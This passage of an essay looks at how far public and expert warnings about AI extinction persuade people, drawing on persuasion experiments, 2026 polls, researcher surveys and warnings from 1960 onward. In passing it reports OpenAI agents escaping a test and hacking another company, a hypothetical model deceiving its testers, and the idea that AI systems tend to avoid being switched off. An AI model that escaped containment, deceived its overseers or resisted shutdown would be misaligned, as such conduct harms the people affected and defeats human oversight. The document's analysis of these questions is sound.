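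These details led participants to expect two kinds of bias. A candidate with an environmental background might have a "knowledge bias", meaning a sincere but one-sided view of the facts. A candidate speaking to environmentalists might have a "reporting bias", meaning a reason to say something other than what they believed. When the speech matched the bias they expected, participants thought a candidate with a knowledge bias was sincere but not especially likely to be right. They thought a candidate with a reporting bias was also insincere. In both cases the speech persuaded them less than one that went against their expectations.

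Both kinds of bias are easy to find among people who warn about AI. Listeners may suspect a knowledge bias in a philosopher who has written about extinction for twenty years, and a reporting bias in an executive whose company is about to sell shares. Giving up shares should reduce suspicion of a reporting bias, but it does almost nothing to reduce suspicion of a knowledge bias.

The research gives two reasons for caution about how much surprise adds to persuasion. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility, but was as persuasive as a speaker the audience knew nothing about. A predictable warning from a philosopher may therefore be as persuasive as an anonymous one. Wood also expected surprise to stop working when a claim is too far from what listeners already believe. They would then look for another explanation of why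 the speaker made it, instead of concluding that the facts were compelling. Somebody who finds the idea of human extinction absurd may decide that an engineer who resigns over it is unwell or wants attention.

Two studies of American politics tested unexpected speakers in real disputes rather than invented ones. In 2017, Adam Berinsky published experiments on rumours about the 2010 health-care law. A rebuttal from an unlikely source, such as a Republican defending the Democratic law, could make people of either party more willing to reject a false rumour. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs reported in 2018 that Republicans who spoke against their party's usual position were the most effective at correcting mistaken beliefs about the scientific consensus on climate change. These politicians had no special knowledge of medicine or climate science, so they were persuasive because of the side they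 came from. By analogy, an AI enthusiast's warning might persuade people even if the enthusiast had never seen an unreleased model.

### When arguments matter more than the speaker

How much the speaker matters also depends on how hard the audience is thinking. In the first experiment in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students read a message with two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Among students who expected to discuss the topic at a later session, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic responded to likability instead.

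The result applies only loosely to warnings about AI, because it concerns likability rather than expertise. It does suggest that an insider's job title counts most with people who give the warning little thought, and least with people who expect to have to defend their view. A legislator's aide preparing for a hearing on AI would probably care more about the quality of the argument than someone scrolling past a post would.

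### Experiments with messages about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, compared two sources of information about AI in an online experiment with 2,142 Americans. Four groups each read a short text about AI and the environment, and a control group read nothing. The texts gave either good news, about the energy AI could save in buildings, or bad news, about the electricity AI consumes. Each text had two almost identical versions, one crediting scientific work and the other a news article.

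Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with the control group, good news raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and 20.7 when it came from the news. Bad news lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and 30.4 when it came from the news. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI features. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes, so chance could easily produce one such result.

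This is good evidence that a few words about the source need not matter when the text itself is concrete and full of figures. It is weaker evidence about insiders, because a journalist who reports a scientist's findings passes on the scientist's authority, and neither of them gives anything up by speaking. The groups were also only large enough to reliably detect differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for scientists.

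The bad news about electricity also affected attitudes the text never mentioned. It lowered participants' ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5.4 points, much less than beliefs about the environment changed. A message can apparently change what people believe about AI far more than what they want governments to do about it.

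A message can also cite agreement among experts as its source. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which pro-AI messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. A warning of extinction that cited expert consensus would be harder to write honestly, because leading experts disagree about the risk.

What a warning is about may matter more than who gives it or how it is worded. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed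 by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Only people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk as high as fourth.

This method makes people choose between messages and doesn't measure whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Someone who finds extinction believable could still pick jobs as the better reason to sign a petition. The test also came before the events of 2026, which may have made extinction seem less remote. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation and conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. If they are right, an insider who warns of extinction is raising a subject most people find less compelling than what AI will do to their work.

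Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems. The headlines also did not distract participants from those problems, though critics commonly complain that warnings of extinction do.

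Nate Soares gave a longer and more personal warning at Harvard University in March 2026. He was president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded.

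Participants chose between seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one range, from 50 to 70 per cent. The average rose less, by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

People who knew least about the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 with a little prior knowledge, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among those who had heard or read a great deal about it, the average rose by 3 points. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them, though 10 people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

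The survey is weak evidence of how persuasive Soares was. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction and was already far more worried than most people. The survey had no control group, some participants may have felt pressure to agree with what they had just heard, and Soares co-wrote the survey himself. Still, the newcomers' answers suggest that an outsider like Soares, who does not work at an AI company, can influence people who haven't heard the argument before if he has an hour to explain it.

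### Why an insider's advantage may not appear in an experiment

In most experiments, everyone reads the message. Brodeur and colleagues paid their participants, and excluded the fastest 5 per cent in each group and anyone who could not name the study's two subjects. Outside an experiment, most people never come across a given warning, and many who do will not read past the headline. Hovland and Weiss limited their conclusions to a "captive audience" for this reason in 1951.

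Suppose that an insider's warning and a professor's warning each persuade 2 per cent of their readers. If 10 million people read the insider's and 100,000 read the professor's, the insider persuades 200,000 people and the professor 2,000. Observers would see a hundredfold difference in influence, while an experiment would correctly find no difference in persuasiveness. Insiders may therefore owe much of their apparent advantage to being noticed, which is the first step of uptake. That would still matter a great deal in politics, but it would not mean that people trust insiders more.

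Experiments that attribute the same text to different speakers also leave out the main thing an insider can offer, which is new information. The text has to be something any of the speakers could plausibly have said, so it cannot include a sentence such as "I watched our next model deceive the people testing it", which a philosopher could not truthfully write. These experiments therefore measure only what the insider's job title adds to a general argument.

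Other differences between experiments and real life can make the speaker seem less important or more important than they are. If Chaiken's result holds for AI, people who read carelessly rely more on who is speaking, so studies of attentive participants will underestimate the speaker's importance. But real audiences also hear replies, including the charge that the speaker is marketing a product or seeking fame, and few experiments include an opponent. Most experiments also measure opinions within minutes. At Yale, trusted sources had an advantage at that point but lost it within a month.

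### A direct test of the insider's advantage

None of these AI studies compares how people respond to the same extinction warning from an insider, an outside academic, a philosopher and an executive. Such an experiment would also need a version with no named speaker, to show whether each speaker makes the warning more or less believable. It would also need a second text in which the same speakers say the danger is small. If people believe insiders more in both texts, it is probably because they think insiders know more, but if they do so only for the warning, it is probably because a warning seems to go against an insider's interests.

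Five speakers and two texts make ten groups. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, the experiment needs about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 16,000 in total. That is large but not unrealistic, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than 10,000 people for theirs.

Researchers should also vary the insider's biography. Some participants would read that the insider had tested unreleased models, and others that the insider had worked on an unrelated product. Separately, some would read that the insider had given up valuable shares, and others that the insider had kept them. Without these variations, researchers couldn't tell whether an insider had persuaded people through access or sacrifice. Participants should estimate the risk themselves before reading, after reading, and again a month later. Before the last estimate,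 a random half would see the speaker's name again.

A further group should see a page of headlines on many subjects, including one about AI that gives the speaker's job, and be free to read whatever they like. If many more of them opened the insider's article than the professor's, but those who read the warning in the main experiment believed the insider no more than the professor, then the insider's advantage would lie in getting attention. If readers in the main experiment also believed the insider more, especially the insider who had tested unreleased models, then audiences would be giving weight to access, as the common view assumes.

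## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Polls show how many people already believe a warning and how far they trust the companies it comes from. They can't replace that experiment, because pollsters rarely vary who gives the warning. Surveys of AI researchers help show whether the insiders who warn the public speak for their profession or only for themselves.

### How many Americans believe the warning

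The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. Seventeen per cent described the destruction of humanity by advanced AI as "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Together, these groups made up 63 per cent of respondents. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. Seventy per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

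The 17 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) describes these people as thinking humanity's end is almost certain. Landymore describes them as almost certain that AI could cause it, which is a much weaker belief, just as someone can be certain that a plane could crash and still think a crash unlikely. "Moderate" is vague too. One person might use it for a 5 per cent chance and another for 40 per cent, so Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent could fall under almost any of the answers.

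Other pollsters found widespread worry in the same weeks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 38 per cent of Americans very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that poll, 64 per cent said AI is developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

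A few months earlier, by contrast, only 27 per cent of registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The magazine surveyed 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

| Poll (2026) | Question | Answer |
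|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27 per cent: likely |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | How large is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63 per cent: moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73 per cent: very or somewhat |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | How fast is AI developing? | 64 per cent: too fast |

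The table paraphrases the questions, but their wording still shows why the numbers differ. People who call something likely usually think it more probable than not. Someone can see a moderate risk at a much lower probability, and be concerned at a lower one still, because concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Quinnipiac's exact question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A person who puts the chance at 1 per cent could truthfully answer "very concerned". All of these results are possible even if public opinion didn't change between May and October.

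Poll results depend as much on the answers offered as on the question, so campaigners for and against a halt to AI development could each cite a recent national poll. When Public First offered a choice between pausing and continuing AI development, 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down.

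Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI and also finds that the results depend on how the question is asked. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it. Yet in all five surveys more people were negative than positive, and in Pew's the ratio was more than five to one. It is therefore well established that American opinion of AI leans negative, but not what proportion of Americans expect a catastrophe.

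Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, and left out polls of volunteers who sign up to answer questions online. Such polls can greatly overstate belief in extreme claims. In one, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but the figure was 3 per cent when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Careless or mischievous answers could likewise inflate the number of people who call human extinction almost certain. Quinnipiac telephones randomly generated numbers, so its 73 per cent is less exposed to this problem than figures from volunteer panels, such as YouGov's.

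The Argument's poll gives the best evidence on how much the belief that extinction is likely matters to those who hold it. Jain reports that 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Since 27 per cent thought it likely in total, only about 2 per cent both thought it likely and ranked AI that highly. Most of the 6 per cent who ranked AI in their top two therefore had some other reason, such as jobs. Jain's title goes too far in saying that the 25 per cent "don't care", because voters could choose only two issues, and someone who sees no way to prevent extinction may sensibly choose the cost of living. Still, politicians who follow voters' priorities would have had little reason to act on the warning in June 2026, even though about a quarter of voters accepted it.

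### Whether a resignation changed minds

The headline figures from different polls do not form a plausible trend. The share of Americans who appeared to believe the warning was 53 per cent in YouGov's poll of October 2025, 27 per cent in The Argument's the following spring and 63 per cent in Politico's in September. If these figures were comparable, belief would have halved in eight months and then more than doubled in just over three. A reader who saw only the last two might conclude that Coxon had persuaded a third of the country.

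To detect whether an event changed public opinion, pollsters have to ask the same question, with the same answer options and method, shortly before and after it. Ipsos has done something close to this for Reuters. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the 1,277 adults in a poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If August's was similar, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 4 points, so chance alone could explain the rise.

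Quinnipiac's repeated question shows no rise. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did. The large increase came earlier, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) puts it at 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Neither Ipsos nor Quinnipiac tracked belief in extinction from AI, which Coxon might have changed without altering people's view of AI in daily life. But these results do rule out a large, sudden turn against AI in general.

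YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 adults it polled were very or somewhat concerned. Hinton then left Google, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. When YouGov asked again that November, the figure was 43 per cent, and by late 2024 it had fallen to 36 per cent, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. The most prominent warnings of 2023 didn't produce a lasting increase in concern, though they may have stopped it from falling faster.

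Concern later rose again, and YouGov recorded an increase during 2025, long before Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026 concern grew from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. If people were mainly responding to what insiders know, some conservatives should have become more worried too. Politics seems a better explanation for much of the change, since Trump champions the industry and liberals tend to distrust what he champions. Conservatives may also have heard fewer of the warnings, or heard them along with more rebuttals.

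Even if a poll repeated exactly the same question, it would be hard to isolate the effect of one resignation. Within about a week of the resignation, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. The public was also taking in the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. Reuters found that 69 per cent of respondents had followed the companies' calls for slower development, so most Americans had noticed at least one warning from inside the industry. Comparing them with the other 31 per cent would not isolate the resignation's effect either, because people who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with.

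Interviewing the same people twice would help. The panel behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) answered the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Another round could show which members changed their answers after September, and whether those who had heard of Coxon changed more than others who had started with similar views. If a survey happens to be under way when an insider resigns, pollsters can also compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after, before the next piece of news arrives.

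### Distrusting companies but believing their warnings

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans distrusted the people who run AI companies, with 45 per cent having no trust in them and 29 per cent not much. Only 3 per cent had a lot. In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. Even if everyone else distrusted the leaders, 47 per cent of Americans would still both distrust them and share the concern they have voiced.

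Trust covers several things, and Politico's poll measured one of them, which is whether people think AI leaders mean what they say about extinction. About half of respondents thought the leaders genuinely believed their warnings, 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing intended to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and the remaining quarter chose neither explanation. Landymore concludes that the public is "buying" what AI leaders say, but the result supports only a narrower claim, because people can think the leaders are sincere without thinking they are right.

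Trust also depends on whether people expect someone to act carefully. A 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center paper in PNAS Nexus compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents judged each group on its credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. AI scientists scored below climate scientists, mainly because respondents saw them as less prudent and worried that their work would have unintended consequences.

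People who think AI companies are careless are more likely to believe an employee who warns that the companies are taking dangerous risks, because the warning largely confirms what they already think. Reuters found that 73 per cent of Americans think AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

Distrust of a company can make a warning from its staff more believable, if listeners think the staff are speaking against their own interests. The 26 per cent who see warnings as marketing don't think this, because they believe the warnings serve the company. Their view explains distrust of executives better than distrust of an employee who resigns, but Politico asked only about leaders.

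AI companies can draw on little public goodwill towards business in general. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then cooled, and that young adults had become more sceptical about how businesses use it (Gallup, 2026). Roser reports that only 9 per cent of Gallup's respondents had a positive view of AI. An insider may therefore gain credibility from leaving a company as well as from having worked there.

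None of these polls can show whether Americans believe technical insiders more than outside academics. Quinnipiac and Politico asked about company leaders, and Annenberg's category of "AI scientists" combines people at companies with people at universities.

### Whether people who warn speak for their field

For years, the usual evidence on researchers' views came from large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The best known, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

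Researchers were as sensitive to wording as the public. When Grace and colleagues specified a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, even though a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many gave an impression rather than a considered estimate. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

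Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of the experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

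Unfamiliarity may cause the lack of concern that Field found. If so, the reassuring majority in larger surveys deserves less weight, because many of its members have never considered the main argument. But the lack of concern could just as easily cause the unfamiliarity, since researchers who find the whole subject far-fetched have no reason to read about it. Field's sample is also small, and experts who choose to answer a survey on extinction may differ from those who don't. Researchers could test whether unfamiliarity is the cause by explaining the argument to a random half of the experts and then comparing the two halves' answers.

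Wider surveys find that AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found them considerably more positive than the public about the technology's benefits. In 2025 Pew compared 1,013 American AI experts with the general public. Of the experts, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and 15 per cent were more concerned than excited. Only 11 per cent of the public were more excited than concerned. These questions cover everything from medical scans to chatbots, so an expert could be excited about AI in daily life and still see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

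People who give dramatic warnings are therefore not representative of AI researchers if they expect disaster, but many researchers share their view that the risk is serious enough to worry about. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years and is still well above the median in Grace and colleagues' survey, though a large minority of the researchers surveyed gave similar figures for longer periods. LeCun's view that the danger is negligible is also unrepresentative of the field.

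Most of these researchers are academics outside the leading AI companies or work on systems far less capable than those companies' models. Conference surveys count a specialist in medical imaging as an AI expert, though that specialist may know no more about an unreleased chatbot than a philosopher does. The surveys are weak evidence of what the few thousand people who build and test the most advanced models think.

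### What staff at an AI company expect

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons between staff at a leading company and the public. In August, 91 per cent of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed about how fast it would improve.

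If staff knew of striking abilities the public had not seen, we would expect them to disagree with the public about the present too. Their access might instead show them how quickly each model surpasses the last, which is good evidence about the near future. Recruitment might also explain the gap, and Anthropic's comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't track employees from before they were hired. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and had an obvious interest in showing that its staff expect great things of the product.

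Outside forecasters have been more cautious, though they were asked about a harder milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

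These dates don't contradict Anthropic's staff. A single system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry decades before AI surpassed the best lawyers, managers and therapists, and AI has advanced quickly since the panel answered in April and May 2026. But well-informed outsiders, including people with proven forecasting records, have expected the most far-reaching changes to take much longer, which is relevant to judging how urgent an insider's warning is. Neither survey measured the probability of extinction. Someone can expect AI to be both powerful by 2030 and safe, and many people at AI companies presumably do.

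### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a general pattern that might explain why some people close to AI are so worried about it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie describes a "certainty trough". People who produced knowledge about the missiles' accuracy had doubts, because they knew how much their figures depended on assumptions and imperfect tests. People who supported the missile programme but did not do the technical work had few doubts. People alienated from the programme, such as advocates of bombers, were also highly doubtful. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology therefore dips in the middle.

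If the pattern holds for the claim that companies can keep AI under control, people who test advanced models should have strong doubts, people who use or invest in AI without seeing the tests should be confident, and people hostile to the industry should also have strong doubts. This would help explain why Anthropic researchers and determined opponents of AI companies often sound alike. It would also mean that listeners should not treat general enthusiasm within the technology industry as evidence against an insider's warning, because the enthusiasts may be too far from the tests to know about the problems.

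Field's survey fits this pattern fairly well. The experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried, as one would expect of people who support a technology without examining its weak points. The public's distrust of AI companies also fits, if three-quarters of Americans count as alienated from the industry. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49 per cent of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all adults. That result fits too, although claiming to know a great deal about AI is very different from testing it.

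Other results do not fit this pattern well. In March 2026, YouGov asked about the danger that any technology, not only AI, would end the human race. People who had worked in the technology industry should have been in the confident middle group, but 43 per cent of them were concerned, against 41 per cent of all adults. In Pew's 2025 survey, the AI experts closer to the products had fewer doubts. Among those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies.

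A defender of the theory could reply, perhaps correctly, that most of Pew's company experts don't test the most advanced models and so belong in the middle of the scale, while the academics belong with the alienated. But if anyone can move a group along the scale after seeing its answers, no survey could refute the theory. A fair test would fix each person's position in advance, then put the same question about loss of control to staff who test unreleased models, sales staff at the same companies, engineers elsewhere, academics and the public.

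The forecasts of Anthropic's staff show that it also matters what people are certain about. The group closest to the technology is far more confident than the public about how capable AI will become, the reverse of MacKenzie's pattern. An insider may be very unsure whether anyone can control the next model but almost certain that it will be extraordinary. Coxon's warning, like most insiders' warnings, depends on both judgements. The trough gives listeners a reason to respect insiders' doubts about control, but not to trust their confidence about capability.

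In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate modellers, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found a further problem with the theory. Some model builders seemed less aware of their models' faults than atmospheric scientists who worked with observations and could compare a model's output with real weather. The builders had worked on their models for years and sometimes spoke of them as if they were the climate itself. If the same is true of AI, the best judges of whether a model is safe may be people who have full access to it but did not build it, such as the outside evaluators whom some companies now allow to test their systems.

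## AI warnings from 1960 to 2022

A warning about AI can go unheeded for decades before people listen. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, traces the fear of advanced machines from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the computer scientist Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Several of the people who gave early warnings had excellent technical credentials, but almost nobody acted on what they said.

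### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed their designers' limitations and so become dangerous. His main evidence was a draughts program that learned by adjusting how it weighed positions based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

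Wiener thought the speed of machines would make them hard to control, because people might not understand a machine's mistake until it was too late to stop it. A factory told to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner before the owner realised that nobody was buying them. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want. Researchers now describe misalignment in much the same way.

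Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous draughts program at IBM, replied in Science four months later. So in 1960 the warning came from a university, while the person who most resembled a technical insider offered reassurance. Samuel insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argues that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

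Samuel's reply does not refute Wiener's argument, because the bottle factory could ruin its owner just by following its instructions, without any will of its own. Later writers also saw much of the danger in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", since a system with a harmless goal can derive an intermediate goal that nobody wanted, such as avoiding being switched off. A reader in 1960 could have noticed the gap in Samuel's reply without knowing how to program.

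Samuel's view was nevertheless well received outside the journal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) told social scientists that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in Fortune, presented Samuel as a moderate in the field. Samuel admitted there that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of them, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

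Burck added an estimate that such a machine would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a brain cell and 1 cent a connection. The article's own figures for the brain, 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, give about $10.5 billion, roughly 100 million times less. Burck was stricter with two academics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned that military computers might react too fast for people to make the decisions. He said only fools would ignore their case, but he objected that it rested on "supposition and extrapolation", although Samuel's reassurance was also an extrapolation.

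In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that the later Wiener had "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called those fears largely unjustified. But Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains. Wiener therefore became more worried as the machines improved, which makes his warning better evidence than one from a lifelong pessimist. The lack of a disaster by 1981 was weak evidence against his warning, since nobody had yet built the kind of machines he feared.

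*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that early warnings such as Wiener's failed to gain much attention from researchers. Still, a leading journal published Wiener's warning, and a relevant expert promptly answered it. Some of the people who mattered noticed the warning but did not believe it.

### Good's last invention

In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, supplied the other half of the modern argument, recursive self-improvement. He expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, to set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing better machines. According to an extract on Bookmate, he wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control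 it.

Good's paper was mostly an argument for building the machine, though that proviso now reads like a warning. He opened by claiming that human survival depended on building one early, and he thought this would probably happen before 2000. He changed his mind late in life, and in autobiographical notes from 1998 he suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction". His forecast of the date failed, but his reasoning about self-improvement did not depend on it. People who judged Good by his track record could therefore reasonably have reached a different view from those who judged his argument.

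### Weizenbaum's quarrel with the field

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had stronger credentials as a builder than Wiener or Good. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people treated it as a sympathetic listener. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. It also accused his colleagues of being an "artificial intelligentsia" dependent on military money, as The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recounts. Weizenbaum worried more about people handing control to machines than about machines escaping human control.

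John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complains that McCarthy repeatedly attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and told outsiders that it grew out of a struggle over academic appointments at MIT. These were attacks on Weizenbaum's motives, and even if they were accurate, they would not show that the book was wrong.

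McCarthy also read the book as an argument that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum replied by quoting his own statement in it that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He had claimed instead that a machine that had not lived a human life would remain alien to some human concerns. They disagreed more directly about therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomies also "cure" people, and that patients who confide in a machine may come to see themselves as objects.

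Two other reviewers at Stanford, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, were less hostile. Both had a stake in the field, having worked together on DENDRAL, an early AI program for identifying molecules. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg worried that Weizenbaum's "technical reputation" would make his anti-technology slogans more persuasive. He was already assuming, half a century ago, that the public gives extra weight to people who build the technology.

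In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) thought that Wiener had raised the same concerns as Weizenbaum in a less inflammatory way. He disliked Weizenbaum's attacks on colleagues and pointed out that his rule against research with irreversible and unforeseeable side effects would rule out almost anything interesting. Both complaints would apply to many warnings since. An insider who accuses named colleagues antagonizes the people best able to confirm the warning, and a remedy that would stop most research gives them a reason to reject the warning.

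Lederberg revised his review, partly in response to Weizenbaum's comments. In September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that McCarthy seemed "disinclined to modify" his review.

AI's slow progress made all these warnings easier to ignore. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Burck found him still standing by the forecast in 1964, but a computer did not beat the champion until 1997. By the mid-1970s Lederberg was dismissing such predictions as "simply wrong". *Large Language Model Safety* describes the "AI winter" that followed, when disappointed funders cut their support and researchers decided that autonomous machines were further off than they had thought. Insiders had badly overestimated what AI could do, so the public had little reason to fear it.

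### The outsiders' argument

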